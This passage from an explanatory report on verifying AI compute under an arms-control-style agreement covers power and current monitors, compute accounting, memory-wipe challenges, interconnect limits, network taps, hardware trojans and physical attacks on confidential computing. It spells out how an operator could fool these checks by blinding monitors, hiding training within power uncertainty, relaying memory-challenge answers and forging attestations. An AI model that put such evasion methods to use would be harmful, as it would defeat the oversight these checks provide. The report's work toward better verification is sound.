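Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In one check, a reference made from about four minutes of answer-writing flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. The verifier should also test the monitor by deliberately running training. Ordinary training would expose the monitor blinded by idling, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of it, but not the one corrupted with 18 windows, which still flagged over 99 per cent. To expose the second monitor, the test training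 has to resemble the declared work as closely as the disguised training does.

A hidden data route matters more during the recording than afterwards. Even if the verifier wipes the machine and watches the operator load only approved software, a small training program could arrive by the hidden route. The verifier could reduce this risk by making the recording without notice.

### The gap between training and undeclared inference

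Kimpson's alarm indicates that the chip is not doing the declared work, so in principle it covers undeclared inference as well as training. But the experiment used only one model, so it did not test inference by another. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every window of it, which shows that it can separate tasks that load the chip differently. Two similar chat models writing answers may look much more alike.

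Secret use of an approved model is harder still to recognise, because the chip is doing the kind of work the operator declared. A hidden request for weapons research and a declared request for a cake recipe can produce the same pattern of current. The building meter doesn't help, since it detects the rhythm of training. To catch this kind of cheating, the verifier has to measure how much work the chips did.

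### Making the work add up

Compute accounting compares the declared work with what the machines could have done. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough of the declared work passes replay, the verifier can gain confidence that the operator had no time or free accelerators for anything else. Cankaya adds that exact replay can also show how heavily each declared request used the machine.

This works best on a busy machine. If the declared requests would keep a pod occupied for 95 per cent of the day, only 5 per cent is left to explain. But customers send fewer requests at night, and the verifier then needs to know whether the spare accelerators really were idle. A power meter could help, since every operation takes energy:

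total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The meter measures only total energy. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the clock speed, all of which the operator controls. An honest run with high-energy operations can therefore use as much energy as a dishonest run with low-energy declared operations and some hidden ones.

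Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work could hide in this uncertainty, using measurements from an Nvidia A100. The worst case comes when declared work fills 42 per cent of the chip's capacity of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is 131 trillion operations per second, and each can take between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The uncertainty in the declared work is therefore

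131 trillion × 1.09 picojoules ≈ 143 watts

The chip's overhead adds another 41 watts of uncertainty, for a total of 184. The hidden operations that use the least energy take about 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 361 trillion of them per second, or 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. It can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden operations use an 8-bit format, which runs twice as fast.

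The 116 per cent figure is an upper limit that an operator may not be able to reach. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy of honest and dishonest runs and hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 41 and 116 per cent, which is far too wide a margin for catching secret research.

The limit falls as the verifier learns more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

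| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy of the declared work, from running it again at a known clock speed | 34% |
| The hidden work resembles one of two measured pieces of a language model | 7.1% |
| The chip stayed loaded throughout and was never cold | 5.9% |

The drop to 34 per cent depends on knowing the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for learning it can be deployed today. If the clock speed is unknown, the limit stays at about 100 per cent. The drop to 7.1 per cent depends on an assumption about what the operator is hiding, and a verifier can't confirm that assumption with a meter.

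Even 5.9 per cent is a lot of computing. In a pod of 576 accelerators, it equals the full output of 34. At 2,000 tokens per second each, those 34 could generate nearly 6 billion tokens a day.

The margin slows the operator more when the hidden work is training. If that work has to use a 16-bit format, as serious training probably would, the limit after rerunning the declared work is 23 per cent. At that rate, a pod of eight GB200 racks would need about 13 months to complete 10^25 operations. All 174 pods of a large site could do it in just over two days if they could work together. Compute accounting and limits on data between pods are therefore much more useful together than alone.

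These examples assume that measurements from one A100 apply to a whole site of newer chips. Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for many chips behind one meter, and they read the energy from a counter on the chip rather than an external meter. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test on 16 H100s that aims to estimate computing from power with an error of at most 10 per cent. An independent team will try to defeat the system, and the results will be public. An error of 10 per cent would be respectable for a first system, but in a 576-accelerator pod it corresponds to about 58 accelerators.

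An operator could also narrow the margin by concentrating its work on fewer chips. If declared work fills 90 per cent of an A100, hidden 8-bit work can't exceed 20 per cent of capacity, whatever the meter shows. The operator could switch off pods without customers, and even a crude meter can confirm that a pod is off.

A fast hidden data route would weaken compute accounting, because the operator could generate the declared answers elsewhere and smuggle them into the pod. The pod would then appear to be producing those answers while its accelerators did something else. Replacing the whole output of a 576-accelerator pod this way would take about 20 megabits per second without compression. At 5 kilobits per second, the operator could free only a small part of one accelerator's capacity for other work.

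### Questions about memory

A hidden model also needs memory. A memory challenge tests what a machine has stored by requesting random pieces of data and timing the reply. If the verifier first has the machine fill its memory with random data, correct and prompt replies show little room for anything else. The verifier can check a memory wipe the same way.

The timing matters because the machine could keep the requested data somewhere else. Cankaya gives about 70 to 200 nanoseconds for reading a server's own memory and 1 to 2 microseconds, roughly 5 to 30 times as long, for fetching data from another server over a fast network. On a carefully tuned connection, the network card's delay varies by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so a probe right next to the server should be able to distinguish local reads from remote ones. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet demonstrated this between servers.

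Related experiments deal with easier cases. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) uses a small external computer to time a single-board computer and so distinguish fast memory from much slower flash storage or disks. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending calculations to a GPU at random times. The GPU can return the results on time only if it has kept an agreed block of data in its fast memory.

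The first wiping tests meant for AI verification come from Amodo Design, which hosts Kimpson's H200. As samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, explains, sending enough random data to fill a rack would take two to three hours at 400 gigabits per second. Amodo instead sends a short seed, and the machine calculates the data itself:

1. The machine fills its memory with values calculated from the seed. Each value depends on earlier ones, so none can be produced without first working through the others.
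2. The verifier asks for the values at random locations. It has to calculate only the parts of the series that it asks about.
3. The machine must answer within a set time. In Amodo's design, rebuilding a missing value in the main memory takes at least 65,536 calculations, and the test machine's processor could do only about 41,000 in the assumed limit of 1 millisecond.

The method wiped over 1,900 megabytes of a Raspberry Pi's 2 gigabytes of memory, as well as an attached drive. Amodo estimates from tests on a server with H200s that wiping the memory of one GB200 compute tray would take about 43 minutes. Wiping disks takes much longer. A 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 over a full write, and at that speed the 15 terabytes in a GB200 tray would take more than 24 hours.

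That is a serious problem for frequent wipes. A weekly 43-minute wipe takes up less than half a per cent of a machine's time, but a weekly 24-hour wipe takes up 14 per cent, and daily wipes of that length would be impossible. Writing to several disks at once may shorten the process, and operators could keep most of the disks in separate machines.

Some memory can't be wiped because it holds the software that does the wiping. Amodo expects to get this remainder below 1 gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes). If that figure applies to each of the 144 trays in a pod, a 70-gigabyte model could survive the wipe with less than half a gigabyte stored on each tray. The verifier would therefore have to check the contents of this software as well. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

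Hidden data routes weaken memory challenges more than they weaken any other instrument. An undeclared drive can store a model while the operator wipes everything else, or a machine elsewhere can calculate the random data from the same seed and send the answers back. Each answer has 256 bits, so with a limit of 1 millisecond, a hidden link of roughly 300 kilobits per second could be enough. Light can travel through fibre to a computer 100 kilometres away and back in that time. Even an ordinary network connection within the data centre would be fast enough, so Amodo's method requires wiping all connected machines at once.

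A limit of 1 microsecond would require a data rate of hundreds of megabits per second and keep the helper within 100 metres. That would rule out most hidden transmitters, but not an overlooked optical fibre. Memory challenges also can't prevent the secret use of an approved model, because that model is allowed to be in memory.

### Slowing the links between chips

A verifier can also make some hidden work impractical by limiting the links between groups of accelerators. Ordinary training depends on these links, but copies of a model serving customers barely need to communicate with each other.

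Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this idea for MIRI on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Text inference averaged around 10 kilobytes per second, and even image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which would have slowed the training more than a thousandfold.

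They also tried low-communication training, in which the servers exchanged updates only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which was easy to detect.

This result doesn't cover the compressed updates used for Covenant-72B. One such update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 33 minutes to send at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest an alarm at 2 gigabytes per hour, so an operator could send about one update an hour without setting it off. At the pace of the Covenant-72B sites, an hourly update would come every 90 steps, which is still within the range that has worked well. The limit would have to be much lower to stop this kind of training with a comfortable margin.

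A lower limit may interfere with honest work. The researchers estimate that a 72-accelerator server running the large model DeepSeek-R1 could need about 1.4 megabytes per second for its prompts and answers, which is more than their limit. The verifier would have to count this frontend traffic separately or set a higher limit for larger servers. Loading a model also briefly exceeds the limit, so the rules would need an exception for that.

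The prototype runs as software on the operator's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable in this implementation". A real system would need separate hardware that physically restricts the connection. They also didn't test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This kind of training consists mostly of inference, so it may need much less communication than the training they measured.

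Limits on the links between pods do nothing against secret inference or training inside one pod. Only a fast hidden data route would weaken them. A leak of 5 kilobits per second is less than a thousandth of the proposed limit, but a hidden modem or fibre between two pods could carry as much as the permitted link or far more, and the limiter would keep reporting normal traffic.

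## Can each side trust the instruments themselves?

The verifier's instruments sit in the operator's building, so each side has reason to distrust them. The verifier fears that the operator has altered them to hide a violation. The operator fears that the instruments send secrets to the verifier, because a network tap reads customers' messages and the sealed computers that answer challenges handle whole models. Cankaya's worst case, in which a government works with all of its domestic companies, applies to both sides.

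Even delivering a device is difficult, because whoever handles it last could have changed it. If the verifier builds it, the operator will want to take it apart before letting it in, and the verifier will then want to check it again. The two sides therefore have to watch each other from the final check until the device is running.

### What each side could do

An operator gains little by unplugging a tap, since the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. The operator would have to replace the tap with one that omits the forbidden traffic and still produces hashes that pass every later challenge. Cankaya expects such an attack to come through the supply chain, the construction work or physical access to the installed device, because a tap with fixed circuits and no software leaves hackers very little to exploit. A power meter is easier to fool because it reports only a number, and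 no later challenge can test whether an old reading was true.

A verifier that wants to steal secrets could hide them in the tap's messages, recruit an inspector to carry them out, or use the same hidden routes as an operator, including radio. Radio is harder for the verifier than for the operator, because the verifier's receiver has to be outside the fence. To limit what the instruments can leak, Cankaya would let the radio and sound sensors around the pods send only an alarm.

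### Why a few bits can be too many

According to MIRI's survey, a few kilobits per second of hidden data in and out of a pod is tolerable. A leak to the verifier can do damage at a far lower rate, because a malicious device can select the most valuable bits to send. A modern encryption key typically has 128 or 256 bits. Sending a 256-bit key takes about a twentieth of a second at 5 kilobits per second, and less than nine months even at one bit a day.

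Part of a key is useful too, because every known bit halves the number of keys left to try. Someone who knows 64 bits of a 128-bit key still has 2^64 possibilities to try, or about 18 billion billion. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would try them all in about seven months. Without the 64 known bits, the same machine would need about 10 billion billion years.

A stolen key is useless without the data it unlocks, which is a good reason for Cankaya's rule that confidential data must not leave the site, even encrypted. But an intelligence agency may already have recorded encrypted traffic outside the building, and the sealed computers may handle real keys. If an operator encrypts traffic inside the data centre, Cankaya and colleagues would have the operator store the keys and supply them for later checks. The sessions would be over by then, so someone who stole the keys could read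 old recordings but not live traffic.

The hashes can also reveal a little. If the operator loads a public file, the verifier could in principle hash the same file and find a match among the stored hashes. The standard remedy is to mix a secret random value into each hash.

### A chip that both sides trust

One solution is to design a single secure chip, let both sides inspect it, and build every instrument around it, but it is hard to show that the chip does nothing besides its job. Tests can confirm that it calculates hashes correctly but can easily miss a hardware trojan (a malicious change to the chip's circuits) that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it.

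Most chip designers have no advanced factory and send a layout of transistors and wires to an outside manufacturer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains what they must then take on trust, including how the masks (the stencils that print the layout) are handled and whether the factory follows the specification. A later software update may not be able to repair or even detect a trojan in the silicon.

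Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, proposed the change to a chip's doping that even an electron microscope can hardly detect. The change is of little use for smuggling data but could compromise an instrument. For instance, if an attacker can guess the output of a device's random-number generator, the random bits used to clean packet headers no longer provide protection. Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a successful trojan would go unreported.

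The most recent review of the problem, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, Oxford, 2026), follows chips from design through manufacturing and finds that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. It covers attacks such as inserting malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers and replacing the bare chip inside its package. It recommends combining several methods, applying the strictest checks to the chips where an attack would do the most harm, and having neutral third parties carry out verification.

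Cankaya is more pessimistic and recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" work on general-purpose processors and accelerators that two rival states can both trust. The disagreement is partly about how much assurance is enough. Layered checks could make a trojan much harder to plant without satisfying a government that has to stake its secrets on the result. Instruments contain far fewer chips than a data centre, so they could get the strictest checks. But a tap's optical receiver needs a complicated signal processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya says securing such a part takes years, even for one country's own use.

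### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear arms control has had the same problem for three decades. An inspector can check whether an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the detailed measurements would reveal design secrets. Researchers therefore built devices called information barriers, which keep the measurements inside and show only yes or no.

Cankaya discusses two of these instruments. CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect completely. TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) uses custom hardware to perform a single logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

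These devices are a good precedent for limiting what an inspector sees, but a less encouraging one for electronics. According to Cankaya, the nuclear researchers failed to build mutually trusted systems for anything more complex than an extremely minimal chip. A review Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

Hashing traffic is a narrow, fixed task, much like the work of the devices used in warhead inspections. Replaying an answer from a large model takes an accelerator or a rack of ordinary processors, which nobody can inspect completely. Monitoring a data centre could also produce thousands of verdicts a day, far more than a warhead inspection does, and each verdict could leak information.

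### Devices that check each other

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a jointly trusted chip. Each side trusts only its own electronics, and both sides inspect the simple glass parts that connect them. A hash travels from the tap to the verifier in six steps:

1. The verifier's tap hashes a group of packets. The parties agree beforehand how many packets go into each hash, since a tap that could decide for itself could encode a message in its decisions.
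2. The tap sends the hash along an optical fibre without a timestamp, whose last digits could hide data. Both parties record the time when the hash arrives.
3. A passive splitter copies the light to the operator. The simplest kind consists of glass fibres fused together, so either side can confirm under a microscope that it contains no electronics.
4. The operator calculates the hash again from its own copy of the traffic and compares the two.
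5. The operator's re-sending device sends the hash on with a new laser, in batches or at random times, to remove any message in the light or the timing.
6. A second splitter gives the verifier's equipment a copy of the re-sent signal, so it can check that the operator changed nothing.

The operator should compare the hashes before sending them on, with its re-sending device holding each hash until the comparison succeeds. A hash commonly has 256 bits, so a malicious tap could send a stolen 256-bit key in place of one. If the operator compared the hashes only after sending them, it would catch the tap, but the key would already have leaked, and a hostile state might consider one important key worth the scandal.

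The verifier's challenges enter the sealed room over a one-way link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the receiving end. Between them is an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. The operator can put splitters on both sides of the isolator, so any light going the wrong way would expose cheating by the verifier.

Cankaya wants at least three small clusters of computers inside the room. The operator trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last. All three receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The clusters need separate suppliers and as little shared code as possible, because the comparison could miss a flaw common to all three.

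Each cluster is also designed so that nobody has to trust the fast accelerator that redoes the calculation. The accelerator receives only the inputs, while a small, simple, trusted computer keeps the operator's claimed answer and compares it with the accelerator's result. Since the accelerator doesn't have the claimed answer, it can't fake a match without doing the calculation.

The small computer can also refuse any program that both sides have not signed. Without this rule, the verifier could load a program that encodes a secret in a series of "violation" and "no violation" verdicts, and all three clusters would agree on every verdict.

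Some of this has a working precedent in TrustGuard, a research system that Cankaya describes. It puts a small "sentry" between an untrusted processor and the outside world, and the sentry lets results out only after checking the processor's work. Its developers tested the system in simulation and built a prototype of the sentry from 3,543 lines of circuit description, short enough that formally proving it correct is realistic. But TrustGuard relies on a single sentry that everyone trusts. Cankaya's version, for several parties that distrust one another, still needs engineering tests and attacks by experts.

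With this approach, inspectors have to confirm where the cables go and that the splitters and isolators are plain optical parts, which is much simpler than examining a chip for trojans. Cankaya wants these parts to be easy to swap, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory at a moment's notice. The cables need continuous monitoring, because a splitter can copy only the light that reaches it. How to install the devices securely is still an open question. So is how to power them, because the sealed room's power cable could carry data out.

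### One bit for every fault

Comparing results before release leaves a small leak, because a device can disagree on purpose. The verifier's cluster could let a verdict through to send a 0 and spoil it to send a 1. Cankaya counts this as one bit per event. Leaking a random 256-bit key would take 256 verdicts, about half of which would have to fail. At 3,200 challenges a day, that would take under two hours, but that many failures would not look accidental.

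A patient verifier needs far fewer faults. If its cluster spoils just one verdict a day and chooses which one, it sends

log₂(3,200) ≈ 11.6 bits a day

The whole key would then take 22 faults over 22 days. The figure of one bit per event therefore holds only if the verifier can't see which verdict failed.

The room could ensure this by releasing all of a day's verdicts together, or none of them if the clusters disagree on any. Each day would then carry at most one bit. If the parties also investigated whenever more than one day failed in a month, the verifier could send only about 5 bits a month, by choosing which day fails, and sending the key would take over four years. An operator that changed its keys every month would be at little risk. However, the verifier would wait up to a day for its results, and accidental faults would delay a whole day's verdicts.

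Cankaya also calls for an agreed limit on faults but doesn't specify a number. The limit has to be stricter for taps because they send many more messages, and the position of one missing hash among a million conveys about 20 bits.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the sealed room. They let the operator prove that a declared model produced a recorded answer without revealing the model or the text, so the verifier would not need its own device to run the replay. The taps would still have to hash the traffic. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, about 30 A100s could produce 3,200 proofs a day. That would be affordable, but frontier models are much larger, and nobody has yet combined such proofs with an exact imitation of an accelerator's rounding.

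### Monitors inside the accelerator

A monitor built into the accelerator could avoid the main weakness of outside instruments, because a smuggled USB drive or a hidden radio wouldn't conceal the work from it. Baker and colleagues think this approach could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error.

The nearest existing technology is confidential computing, which cloud companies sell to customers who don't want the provider to see their data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes three guarantees:

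- Confidentiality: the hardware encrypts a customer's memory with keys that the provider's software never has.
- Integrity: the provider can't tamper with that memory.
- Attestation: the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded, and a distant customer can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

Nvidia extends this protection to its accelerators and encrypts the links between them. In a verification scheme, the attested software could block unapproved models. Its log of requests would also help reveal secret use of an approved model, which power meters and memory checks can hardly detect. The hardware is already on sale, and it keeps the operator's data encrypted.

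The verifier still has to trust the manufacturer and a design that few outsiders understand. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

Attestation also shows what software a machine runs but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker diverted a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. An operator might likewise use a compliant machine to pass the check on behalf of a noncompliant one. The verifier would therefore need an independent way to match each attestation to a particular machine, such as an inspection.

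### The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

Confidential computing has an even more serious weakness when the suspect owns the machine. Since 2025, several research teams have broken it by inserting a small device between a server's main processor and its memory. Three of these attacks show how cheap this has become:

| Attack | Affected products | Cost of equipment | Result | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
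| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory | $50 | Access to protected data | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation keys | AMD: no fix planned; Intel: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | Tampering with protected memory; forged attestations on TDX | Researchers informed both companies before publication |

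A dishonest operator could use these attacks to deceive a verifier. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use the keys stolen with TEE.fail to get past Nvidia's checks and run AI workloads without any protection. A verifier relying on those checks would believe that the accelerators were running approved software. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) changed the record of what a virtual machine had loaded, so a machine under their control passed attestation as a trusted one. They needed only one brief visit to install the device. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this is the first attack of its kind to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it.

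One stolen key can cast doubt on many machines. As Keysight (2025) points out about Intel's SGX, a verifier can't tell whether a compromised key signed an attestation.

The vendors say their products do not promise to prevent these attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives this as its reason for not planning a fix, and Intel restates its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Their position is defensible for ordinary cloud services. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack because someone has to install the device on the machine itself. It also says that removing the cause of the two 2025 attacks would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor.

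Under an AI agreement, however, the data centre's guards work for the suspected attacker. On-chip monitoring would therefore need guards whom the verifier trusts to watch the server from the moment it is delivered. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding one of these devices, because it is a visible circuit board beside the memory, but they would have to open the server.

These attacks don't show that every built-in monitor must fail. All three targeted the main processor's memory modules, which plug into sockets, while an accelerator's own memory sits inside the chip package. An accelerator that could attest to its own integrity without the main processor might resist them, though it could still contain a trojan.

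Manufacturers can also design chips to resist physical attacks when customers ask for it. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Chips of this kind might suit a network tap, though they are not data-centre accelerators. A rival state would still have to trust AMD or find its own supplier.

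### Locked boxes around the chips

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a proposal somewhere between a tap and a built-in monitor. It puts a separate security processor next to the accelerator and encloses both in a box that resists tampering or reveals it. The security processor checks the data going in and out against agreed rules. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG as a form of network tap because a device that both sides have vetted intercepts the data between chips.

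The main advantage is that engineers can keep the security processor simple and replace its rules as an agreement changes, without making the accelerator slower or simpler. A box around a whole server would also make it much harder to insert a device next to the memory. Because the monitor sits so close to the accelerator, it would have access to traffic that never reaches the frontend link.

But if both sides depend on the same security processor, they again have to trust a single chip. Each side could supply its own processor and compare the results, as in Cankaya's design, but every box would then need more hardware. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip, and they list tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved engineering problem. The box also needs openings for power, cooling and data, so it has the same leaks as a shielded pod, on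 a smaller scale.

Even with a box, guards are still needed, because somebody has to check that it is intact and that the operator hasn't replaced it with a copy. If the box works, inspectors could do this from outside, which would be quicker and reveal less than opening servers. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab planned to release its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow. An agreement in the near future would therefore probably have to begin with external devices.

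Both external devices and built-in monitors need guards near the servers, but a lapse can do more lasting damage to built-in monitoring. If a technician gets a USB drive past the guards, the operator gets one load of data out, and the external taps still record everything else correctly. But a technician who installs a device that forges a built-in monitor's attestations lets the operator deceive the verifier until somebody opens that server. The two approaches would work better together, because the operator would then have to both forge the chip's log and get around the tap.

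## What does an alarm, or the absence of one, tell the verifier?

A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it, so the verifier doesn't need perfect instruments. How good they must be depends on what the operator could win and lose. Cankaya gives the condition for deterrence: the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the expected gain. If *p* is the chance that the verifier ever detects the cheating, *L* the penalty and *G* the gain, cheating doesn't pay when

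*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose cheating would be worth $10 billion to the operator. To deter cheating, the verifier needs a chance of detection above 50 per cent if the penalty is $20 billion, but only above 5 per cent if it is $200 billion.

This assumes that the operator keeps its gain after being caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) compares a similar case to letting a bank robber keep the money, which weakens the deterrent. If detection comes early enough to take the gain away, the operator profits only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, or *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

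| Case | Gain | Penalty the operator expects | Detection needed if it keeps the gain | Detection needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest penalty | $10 billion | $20 billion | over 50% | over 33% |
| Severe penalty | $10 billion | $200 billion | over 5% | over 4.8% |
| Decisive lead | $1,000 billion | $200 billion | impossible | over 83% |
| Severe penalty, but the operator sees only a 1-in-20 chance of having to pay it | $10 billion | $10 billion | impossible | over 50% |
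| No penalty beyond losing the gain | $10 billion | none | impossible | impossible |

Even certain detection fails if it comes after a cheater has gained a decisive lead. Timing matters for smuggled data because nobody can reliably recover a model once it has left the building. A power alarm during secret training may still come in time, but proof a year later may be too late.

Arms control has long faced the problem that states may not believe they will be punished for a violation. The strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, discusses a later article in which Iklé wrote that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". If the injured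 states merely rebuild the weapons they gave up, the violator risks almost nothing, which is the case in the last row of the table. Roberts adds that states the violation doesn't threaten have little reason to help punish it, and may find it easier to dispute the evidence.

The chance of detection is also much less certain for a data centre than in cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's protocols let two parties calculate a joint result from secret data, and guarantee a minimum chance of catching a cheat, whatever method the cheat uses. One protocol can guarantee a 50 per cent chance, or about 90 per cent with more computing. Nobody can prove such a minimum for a data centre, so a verifier can only measure how often its instruments detect the cheating methods that somebody has tested.

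### Do the layers multiply?

If two independent checks each miss 20 per cent of violations, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. A third check of the same quality would bring this below 1 per cent. This calculation holds only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons.

Suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a bribed guard or a design flaw common to both instruments. That cause defeats both checks 10 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, each check misses about 11 per cent on its own, so the two together miss

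0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 11 per cent

That is nearly three times the 4 per cent. Adding more checks that the same guard can defeat will never bring the figure below 10 per cent.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", which is truer of some pairs than others. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would both fail if the operator confined the secret to a few loyal people who lie well. Network taps and power sensors collect different evidence, but both may rely on the same kind of trusted computers to analyse it. On-chip logs and external devices both need guards near the servers. National intelligence agencies are probably the most independent layer, since they don't need the operator's permission.

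The multiplied figure is even less reliable if the operator can rehearse on a private copy of the system. Suppose there are 50 ways to smuggle data, of which two always get past both checks and the other 48 never do. A test team choosing methods at random would measure a 4 per cent miss rate. An operator that had tried all 50 on its copy would use one of the two that work and never get caught.

Some things are hard to copy, including the verifier's random choices and an employee's decision to report the scheme. Cankaya adds that the verifier can recheck old records with newer software, so the operator would have to predict what future software will miss. But this only works if the operator keeps the records. To protect customers' privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data for perhaps only a few days when no discrepancy turns up. The parties would have to choose between privacy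 and the ability to recheck records later, and for the most sensitive data they might well choose privacy.

### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

Kimpson's current sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single accelerator. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour

If an analyst needed ten minutes to look into each one, about 1,900 analysts would have to be at work around the clock.

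However, this rate is based on a single false alarm, which came while the chip was idle. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is consistent with a rate of about 290 to 63,000 an hour across the site (a 95 per cent range). For a busy chip, Kimpson's upper limit is 6.3 false alarms an hour, or 630,000 across the site.

With more equipment, it would be easy to get a better estimate of the false-alarm rate. Three chip-years of honest work without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one per chip per year. A thousand accelerators with probes could collect that much data in 26 hours. Even one false alarm per chip per year would mean 11 an hour across the site.

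Sorting the alarms by score wouldn't help, because hidden training, open training and work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71 in Kimpson's recordings. The verifier could look for clusters of alarms instead. At the measured rate, a pod of 576 accelerators would produce about 65 scattered false alarms an hour, whereas a training run across the pod should set off hundreds at once. But an honest operator that forgot to declare a new type of work could also cause a cluster, and an operator hiding work could avoid one by using only a few accelerators in each pod.

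Another option is to act only when a second instrument confirms the alarm. Communications of the ACM describes MagTracer, a $3 magnetic sensor that detects secret cryptocurrency mining on GPUs. Its developers report false-positive rates below 0.7 per cent on all 14 GPU models they tested. If a second instrument wrongly confirmed 0.7 per cent of the false alarms, their number would fall from 11,000 an hour to about 80.

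A magnetic sensor would be a poor choice for confirming a current sensor's alarm, though, because the current creates the magnetic field. An unusual but innocent change in the current would probably set off both sensors. A memory check would be more independent.

Requiring confirmation also lets more cheating through. Two checks that each miss 20 per cent of violations together miss only 4 per cent if the verifier acts when either one raises an alarm. If it waits for both, it catches 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and misses 36 per cent. A verifier therefore can't claim both the low miss rate of acting on either alarm and the low false-alarm rate of waiting for two.

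The United States faced a similar choice with its Vela satellites, which watched for nuclear explosions. In September 1979 one of them recorded a flash that closely resembled those from earlier nuclear explosions. *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, a White House memo (Press, 1980), reports that an expert panel thought the flash was probably a false alarm, partly because no other evidence persuasively confirmed an explosion. The panel couldn't rule one out, and officials at the weapons laboratories remained convinced that there had been one. Press advised intelligence agencies to keep their detection thresholds low and accept occasional false alarms rather than miss real events. That advice is sensible when experts can spend months on one flash, but a verifier with 100,000 sensors can follow it only if machines handle nearly all the alarms.

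### A fault, a software error or cheating

The verifier still has to explain any alarm that remains after this filtering. When a replayed answer doesn't match its record, the cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit or an error in the checking software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The deterrent weakens if the operator can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but a verifier that treats every malfunction as cheating will soon cause the agreement to collapse.

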